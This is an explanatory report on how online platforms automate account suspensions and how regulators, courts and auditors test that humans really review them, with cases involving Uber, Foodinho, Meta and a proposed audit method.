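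During the trial, the platform can avoid most of that harm by suspending an account only if both versions flag it. Honest users then benefit immediately when the new version corrects one of the old version's mistakes, and its new mistakes can't get them suspended. However, some rule-breakers whom only one version detects will stay active longer.

### When the queue is full

Even a careful release can bring more appeals than the platform's reviewers can handle. Software must not refuse the extra appeals. When an appeal passes its deadline, the gate should either let the penalty lapse or keep a temporary hold in place for a reason an employee has recorded.

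There is a good case for letting penalties lapse when appeals are overdue, because 86% of appeals after the faulty release come from honest users. If the platform did this in 19,980 overdue cases a month, and these were typical appeals, it would reopen about 17,250 honest accounts and 2,730 that belong to rule-breakers. Reviewers can improve on that ratio by looking first at the cases where a mistaken restoration would do the most harm. The platform can also reopen an account with limits, for instance by letting Marta sell while delaying her payouts for a few days.

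Fraudsters would have a reason to flood the queue, since a long enough backlog would lift the holds on their accounts. An employee can extend the holds on accounts linked to a fraud ring, but not on every account in the queue.

A platform should also slow down its own suspensions when appeals back up. If the oldest urgent appeal has waited more than three days, the gate can stop accepting new suspensions for minor offences until reviewers catch up. Managers who want to suspend more people then have to pay for more reviewers. Otherwise, they can increase suspensions at no cost to their own budget and leave the appeals team to handle the extra appeals.

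### Rolling back and reopening every case

Once staff find a fault, they should switch back to the previous version and stop anything that cannot be undone, such as the deletion of suspended users' files. They can then use the gate's log to find every account that the faulty version restricted.

Suppose the illustrative platform's new model ran for a month before anyone noticed that it had suspended 49,950 honest users whom the old model would have left alone. About 19,980 of them appealed. If the platform reopened only those cases, the other 29,970 users would stay suspended because of a known fault. The platform can instead rescore all the affected accounts with the old model and restore those that no longer reach the threshold. Software can do this alone because these corrections favour the users. Users whose accounts the old model also flags keep their right to appeal.

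Companies differ in how much of this work they announce. X gave a percentage but no total. *A summary of the X account ban wave in March 2026* (2026) advises users who are still suspended to appeal through a form that may appear when they log in, so they have to find the mistake themselves. Discord said it had reinstated everyone. Staff can verify such a claim by asking a sample of users to log in, which would also catch false "account restored" emails like those X users described.

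In November 2026, Google locked the software developer Noah Dunnagan out of his account and suggested that a bot might have created it. Senior staff noticed his complaint on X and reinstated him, according to TechRadar's *Google admits it's been banning accounts by mistake*. Google called the case a rare false positive. It promised fewer such errors and wider use of text-message verification in a statement reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Can Gemini Or Antigravity Policy Violation Affect Your Entire Google Account?* Text-message verification should help many people within minutes, but not those whose phone number on the account has been changed by a hacker. Google did not mention reopening the cases of other users locked out by the same signals.

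A regulator can force a company to review its past automated decisions. In December 2018, Tumblr banned adult content and relied on automated tools to find it, telling users, "We know there will be mistakes", according to the digital rights group EFF. EFF's *What Tumblr’s Ban on 'Adult Content' Actually Did* describes the absurd removals that users soon shared. In a 2022 settlement with New York City's human rights commission, Tumblr agreed to review thousands of old cases, revise its appeals process and hire an expert to look for bias in its software, according to another Verge article on thevergetoday.pages.dev. By then, more than three years after the ban, many of the affected users had probably left.

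Reversing a wrongful suspension takes more than restoring access. After OpenAI wrongly suspended some accounts, staff were still working through the effects on subscriptions and credits once users could log in again, according to its status page. A marketplace would also have to release held money, cancel strikes, correct risk scores and notify any company that had received a report about the user. Engineers have to remove the wrongful suspensions from the training data.

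Some losses need compensation. According to TechIssuesToday's *Discord apologizes for mass bans, offers Nitro as compensation*, Discord gave three months of its paid service to users it had banned in an earlier error, when its child-safety filters reacted to a video game announcement. That may satisfy someone who lost a week of chat, but a seller who lost a week's income would need money.

### When the law requires a new assessment

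Four laws oblige companies to reconsider the risks of automated systems, but they set very different timetables.

| Law | When an assessment is due | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 35 | Before high-risk processing starts, with a review at least when the risk changes | The company judges whether the risk has changed |
| DSA, Article 34 | Every year, and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on systemic risks | It covers only services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |
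| California's privacy regulations | Before processing starts, at least every three years, and within 45 days of a material change | The company can release the change first |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 10 | At least every two years, with workers' representatives | A faulty release can fall between two evaluations |

The GDPR comes closest to a check on each release. It requires an impact assessment before a company bases legally or similarly significant decisions on systematic, extensive automated evaluation of people. A 50% rise in wrongful suspensions clearly changes the risk, but a company that hasn't tested its new model won't know to expect it. Inside Privacy reports that the UK ICO's draft guidance points to the likely need for an impact assessment and the importance of mechanisms for diagnosing quality problems.

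Article 34 of the DSA requires very large services to assess their effects on fundamental rights, including the effects of their moderation systems and of how they enforce their terms. They must do this every year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact. It is debatable whether a changed moderation threshold counts as such a feature, so a platform could argue that it has launched nothing new and wait for the annual assessment.

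California's 45-day deadline starts only when the company makes the change. In that time, the faulty model would wrongly suspend about 75,000 more honest users than the old one. The rule encourages a company to document its risks, but a staged release would help those users far more.

The Platform Work Directive requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee their automated systems. These staff must have the training and authority to override automated decisions, and platforms must protect them from dismissal or discipline for doing so. Where national law includes these duties, drivers and couriers can cite them to argue against cuts in review staff. If an evaluation finds that decisions have infringed workers' rights, or that the system creates a high risk of discrimination, the platform must take steps such as changing the system or stopping its use.

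These timetables are all too slow to replace a platform's own triggers for reassessment. A platform could require a new assessment whenever a release changes the number of covered penalties by more than 10%, the platform changes vendors, or software gains a new permission over accounts.

### When the law itself loosens

On 5 February 2026, the UK moved from prohibiting most significant solely automated decisions, with exceptions, to permitting most of them with safeguards. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) explains that the change is not retroactive. If software had closed a London seller's account on 4 February, she could have argued that none of the exceptions applied. If it had closed the account a day later, she would generally have had to argue that the company's safeguards were inadequate.

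The ICO, quoted by Inside Privacy, describes the new system as "a right of challenge with safeguards". This right helps people who use it, but only about 40% of wrongly suspended users on the illustrative platform reach a reviewer, so a protection that begins with a challenge would leave the other 60% suspended. Under the old rule, a company needed a legal ground before it let software decide, whether or not anyone complained.

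The details can still change. The planned statutory code of practice could settle how closely a reviewer must examine each case. The UK Act also lets ministers specify which kinds of cases do or don't have meaningful human involvement, through regulations that Parliament must approve. A review process designed to meet the present definition exactly may not meet a later one.

The EU is considering a smaller change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting part of Article 22 of the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The present article allows a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract, and data protection authorities have interpreted "necessary" strictly, so automation doesn't qualify if a less intrusive method could achieve the same goal. The Commission's text would allow the decision even if a human could have made it.

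A marketplace could then argue more easily that it needs automatic suspensions to perform its contracts with sellers, even though an employee could have decided Marta's case. The proposal would keep her right to obtain human intervention and contest the decision. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must both approve a text before it takes effect, and they may change the wording. Until then, the stricter reading of "necessary" applies.

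How well an internal limit survives such reforms depends partly on its wording. A promise to avoid "automated decisions that the law prohibits" would have covered fewer decisions in the UK as soon as the law changed, while a rule that names "suspending an account through which a user earns money" would have kept its scope.

The company's reasons for keeping the rule may still weaken. On the illustrative platform, 69 reviewers cost €276,000 a month, or about €11.50 for each honest user whose account they restore. As long as the law requires human review, that spending also protects the company from fines and lawsuits. If the legal duty ends, a finance director can call all of it voluntary.

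A limit that the company can repeal whenever it likes is arguably no limit at all, and some evidence supports that view. AI developers have loosened their own terms of use more than once, and Uber's promise of human review varies from country to country. A private policy is probably little more dependable than the current managers' willingness to pay for it.

A published limit is harder to abandon. If the platform includes it in its contract with users and promises 90 days' notice of any change, a seller whom software permanently bans before a change takes effect may have a claim for breach of contract, even where no statute gives her a right to human review. Much depends on the contract, since many platforms reserve the right to change their terms at will. The notice period gives users time to withdraw their money and move their business. The company can also commit to judging each case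 under the version of the limit that applied on the day of the suspension, so that cases already in the queue would still get human review if the limit were repealed.

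## How regulators, courts and auditors test the limit

Users can't see whether a platform keeps to its limit, because most of the evidence is in the platform's records, which courts and regulators can demand. Drivers have challenged Uber's claims about human review through both the Dutch courts and Europe's data protection authorities.

### Uber's risk team in court

In 2021, drivers Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud argued before the Amsterdam District Court that software had made the decisions. Uber replied that its "Operational Risk team" had made them (EU Law Analysis, 2021), and the court accepted that people were involved.

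The drivers appealed. On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in three linked cases, two against Uber and one against Ola Cabs, another ride-hailing company. Uber claimed its risk team in Kraków had investigated each driver by hand after a signal of possible fraud. But according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the judgment, nobody had contacted the drivers personally or heard their side. The court also had no example of the risk team talking to a driver after a temporary block and then deciding whether to make it permanent. The barrister Turner (2023) quotes the court's finding that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

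The court held that the decisions about three of the drivers were solely automated and breached Article 22 of the GDPR, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. (WageIndicator's closing paragraph gives the opposite result, but that contradicts its own account of the court's reasoning.)

Uber lost because it had not shown that its staff's work made any difference, not because the court established that nobody in Kraków had opened the files. Putting the burden of proof on the company is reasonable, since the drivers had no way to find out what had happened in Kraków, though it is hard on a company whose reviewers are careful but keep poor records. Ten files in which an employee had questioned a driver and then cleared him would have helped Uber more than any description of the team.

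The judgments also required Uber to give drivers the personal data behind its decisions so that they could check it, and the court did not accept trade secrets as a reason to refuse completely. In the Ola case, drivers asked for their "fraud probability score", their "earning profile" and information about how the company allocated trips, according to WageIndicator. Metikoš (2023), a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, writes that the court largely granted the requests in all three cases.

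In October 2023, the district court found that Uber had still not properly explained its automated decisions to dismiss two drivers, from the UK and Portugal, despite the drivers' earlier win in court. It ordered Uber to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement from ADCU, the drivers' union that helped bring the case. At that rate, another year of delay would have cost €1.46 million, which a company of Uber's size could easily afford.

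### The fine of €825 million

The second challenge began in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, complained to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of 171 Uber drivers. The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), took over the case because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. The complaint first led to a €10 million fine in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and a €290 million fine in 2024 for sending data outside the EU, according to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026).

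The Dutch data protection authority (AP) fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated driver deactivations, the second-largest fine yet under the GDPR. The fine covers incidents between 2018 and 2022. The decision is dated 17 August 2026, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, and the AP announced it four days later.

The AP found that software had temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to raise the fare. It had also deactivated drivers with low customer ratings, temporarily at first and permanently if the ratings stayed low. The CNIL describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automation. Uber has since stopped the violations, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated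 decision-making*, a summary from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities.

Uber disputes part of this. It told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it did not make them permanent without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations of any kind. The last claim contradicts the AP's finding about low ratings, and Uber's records from the time should show which is correct. The two disagree less about fraud, because the AP's finding there concerns only temporary deactivations.

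Uber also called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out the other four years and everyone suspended over suspected fraud. The AP has not published a total.

If the decision stands, it will also affect when platforms schedule human review. The AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said of the deactivations, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being." On that view, neither offering a good appeal afterwards nor calling the suspension temporary makes an automatic suspension lawful. An automation boundary permits later human review, so a platform could keep to one and still break the GDPR unless one of Article 22's exceptions applies.

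The fine may be reduced or annulled. By 8 October 2026, Uber had appealed and no court had given a final judgment, according to the European Data Protection Board. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) puts the fine at about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover, just under half the legal maximum of 4%. It also cites an analysis in which nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far had been annulled or were under challenge.

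Enforcement was also slow. The fine came six years after the complaint, and the incidents continued for two of those years. The case began only because drivers knew enough to complain. In an AP survey reported by PPC Land, almost two-fifths of people in the Netherlands did not know they could ask for a person to step in.

PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, told Reuters that it was preparing a class action for compensation. Another foundation has brought a collective claim, listed on the Dutch courts' website, Rechtspraak, as *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*. It alleges that Uber also breaches Article 22 when its software sets the pay for each trip and assigns trips to drivers. No court has ruled on those allegations. If a court accepted them, Uber could hardly have an employee price every trip, so it would need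 to qualify for one of the article's exceptions or change how the system works.

### Italy's case against Foodinho

In November 2024, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo, €5 million over its treatment of more than 35,000 couriers' data. The Garante opened the investigation after a courier died in a road accident during a delivery and the company's system sent a message that it had deactivated his account.

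The two authorities concentrated on different failures. In the Uber case, the AP objected that no person had taken part before the software cut drivers off. The Garante objected that Foodinho's couriers lacked the safeguards that must accompany an automated decision even when Article 22 permits it, including a way to obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Garante's objection is closer to an automation boundary. It also examined how Foodinho scored and allocated work, and ordered the company to rewrite the messages it sends couriers when it blocks them.

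The same authority had fined Foodinho €2.6 million in 2021, partly over its algorithmic management of couriers. A fine therefore isn't good evidence that a company has fixed its process, so the regulator has to go back and test it.

### The Commission's case against Meta's appeals

The European Commission supervises the largest platforms under the DSA. In October 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Facebook's and Instagram's appeals systems broke the law, because users did not appear able to explain their side or supply evidence. A preliminary finding sets out the Commission's objections, and the company can respond before any final decision.

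In November 2026, the Commission made Meta's promises to simplify its appeals legally binding instead of fining the company. Such commitments generally close a case without a ruling that the company broke the law, but the Commission can reopen the case if the company breaks them.

This may get users a better appeal form sooner than years of litigation would. But the objection was about what users can send, so Meta could meet it by adding a text box and an upload button while software still rejected appeals without anyone reading the attachments. An outsider can check in a few minutes whether the button exists, but would need Meta's logs to find out whether a person opens the file.

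### Independent dispute bodies and DSA audits

Users in the EU who lose an internal appeal can go to an independent dispute body that a national regulator has certified under Article 21 of the DSA. The user chooses the body and pays little or nothing, and the body should normally decide within 90 days. The platform has to engage in good faith, but it doesn't have to follow the decision.

That weakness matters for limits on automated decisions. Suppose Marta's marketplace let software reject her appeal and then pointed her to a dispute body. A person there might read her invoice carefully and agree with her, but could not restore her account. The marketplace would still need someone who could reverse the suspension.

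Dispute bodies are more useful as a check on individual decisions, because their staff don't work for the platform. But only determined users take a case to one, so the high share of decisions that Appeals Centre Europe overturned isn't the platforms' overall error rate. It also doesn't show whether a person or a machine made the original decisions, since a dispute body can overturn a careful employee's decision or uphold an automated one.

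Under Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), very large platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit of their compliance every year. They must also publish the report. For each obligation, the auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative one. The company chooses its auditor, but the DSA bans fees that depend on the result and limits other business between the two.

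Auditors assess a platform's complaint handling against Article 20. An auditor who shared Griffin and Stallman's view that staff need not read every complaint could give a positive opinion to a platform where software rejected individual appeals and employees studied samples. Readers of an audit report should check what the auditor tested. A written policy and a demonstration by the platform's engineers are much weaker evidence than closed appeals that the auditor picked at random.

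### Platform workers in Seattle and California

Seattle's deactivation ordinance, in force since January 2025, covers couriers and others who find work through apps. Washington state law covers rideshare drivers instead. The ordinance usually requires companies to give 14 days' notice, hand over the records behind a deactivation and let the worker challenge it. Someone at the company with the authority to reinstate the worker must certify the company's response to a challenge.

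This certificate makes a particular employee responsible for each refusal, and an investigator can ask that employee what she read. But an employee could sign a hundred statements that software has drafted, so the signature alone doesn't prove that she considered any of them. The class action against DoorDash may show how much evidence a court expects.

California's law of September 2026 against firing by AI alone helps a deactivated driver only if it covers independent contractors and treats deactivation as a firing. Proposition 22, which voters approved in 2020, lets companies that meet certain conditions treat app drivers as contractors, so a ban that protected only employees would miss most of them. The EU's Platform Work Directive, by contrast, also covers the self-employed. Proposition 22 also requires companies to provide an appeals process for drivers whose contracts they terminate,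 but it doesn't require a person to decide the appeal.

### A working audit

The cases suggest how an auditor could test a limit directly. The five tests below assume that a regulator, a court or the platform has given her access. Without that access, she can still run test appeals and help users request their own data under the GDPR, as the French drivers did.

| Test | What a failure proves | What a pass leaves open |
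|---|---|---|
| Match penalties with human decision records | The platform can't show that a person made the required decision | Whether the person considered the case |
| Replay closed cases | Reviewers left wrongful suspensions in place | Whether a person made the original decisions |
| Appeal from a locked-out account | At least one route to a person is broken | Whether other users get through |
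| Compare time logs with payroll | Reviewers can't have spent the time the platform claims | Whether they used their time well |
| Try to finalise a penalty without a human decision | Software can bypass the limit in the tested version | Whether the live system has another way around it |

The auditor should demand the list of covered decisions and every change to it, the log of penalties, the human decision records, the notices and the appeals. She should start from the database of restricted accounts, because if the platform chooses the files, it may leave out users whose penalties never produced a file.

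At the rates found with the seeded cases, reviewers on the illustrative platform refuse about 25,000 of the 49,460 appeals each month. Software can check whether each refusal has a decision record. If the auditor could check only 300 refusals chosen at random, and found a valid record for each, up to about 1% of all refusals, or 250 a month, might still lack one. She should also ask for cases in which a reviewer contacted the user and cases in which a reviewer disagreed with the software, neither of which the Amsterdam court received.

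Next, the auditor gives experienced outside reviewers 300 closed cases in which the platform refused the user's appeal. She mixes in some successful appeals and removes the results so that the reviewers can't guess them. About 16,000 of the platform's 25,000 monthly refusals involve honest users, so reviewers who made no mistakes would find that about 64% of the refusals were wrong, give or take five percentage points.

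In practice they would find fewer, because they would read the same incomplete files. The auditor can ask some of the users for more evidence, or confirm an invoice with the shop that issued it. She should also replay some suspensions that nobody appealed. A good result would still not prove that a human was involved, since software can make correct decisions on its own.

To test its appeals process, the platform suspends paid testers' accounts, as it does when measuring how many users get through. The testers then appeal without logging in, using only the notice they received. They should have no contacts at the company, because connections can change the result, as they did for the journalist in the Oversight Board's first account case.

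Auditors can no longer tell from a fluent, specific reply that a person wrote it, so each tester records the case number and the auditor looks up who opened the file. One tester stuck in a loop of chatbot links is enough to prove that the loop exists. But even if all of 20 testers reach a person with the power to restore their accounts, as many as 14% of users in the same position could still fail to reach one.

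Auditors can use time records to check how long reviewers spend on appeals. At ten minutes each, 49,460 appeals a month take about 8,240 hours. If the payroll shows only 4,000 hours of reviewing, the average is under five minutes, regardless of the platform's policy. If the log for an individual appeal shows that a reviewer refused it nine seconds after opening it, the reviewer has not read a six-page contract. Such logs could also help establish whether people decided the YouTube appeals that creators say they lost within minutes.

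Long review times are weaker evidence, because a file can stay open while the reviewer does something else. If managers set targets for review time, reviewers will learn to leave files open. The auditor should also check which documents each reviewer opened, and compare the time logs with the results of seeded cases.

**Bypass attempts.** In a test copy of the platform's systems, an engineer tries to close an invented seller's account permanently without a valid human decision. She makes at least six attempts:

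1. with no decision record
2. with a record for a different seller
3. with a record that an AI agent has signed
4. under a new name for the penalty
5. through an old administration tool
6. by letting the seller's appeal pass its deadline

The system should refuse and log every attempt. The engineer then has a reviewer clear the seller and checks that the account works again. This last check would have exposed a bug like Discord's.

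The test copy may differ from the live system, so the auditor compares their software versions and settings. She also searches the past month's live data for permanent account closures that have no matching entry in the enforcement gate's log. If she finds one, she should trace it to the tool that closed the account and look up every other account that tool has closed.
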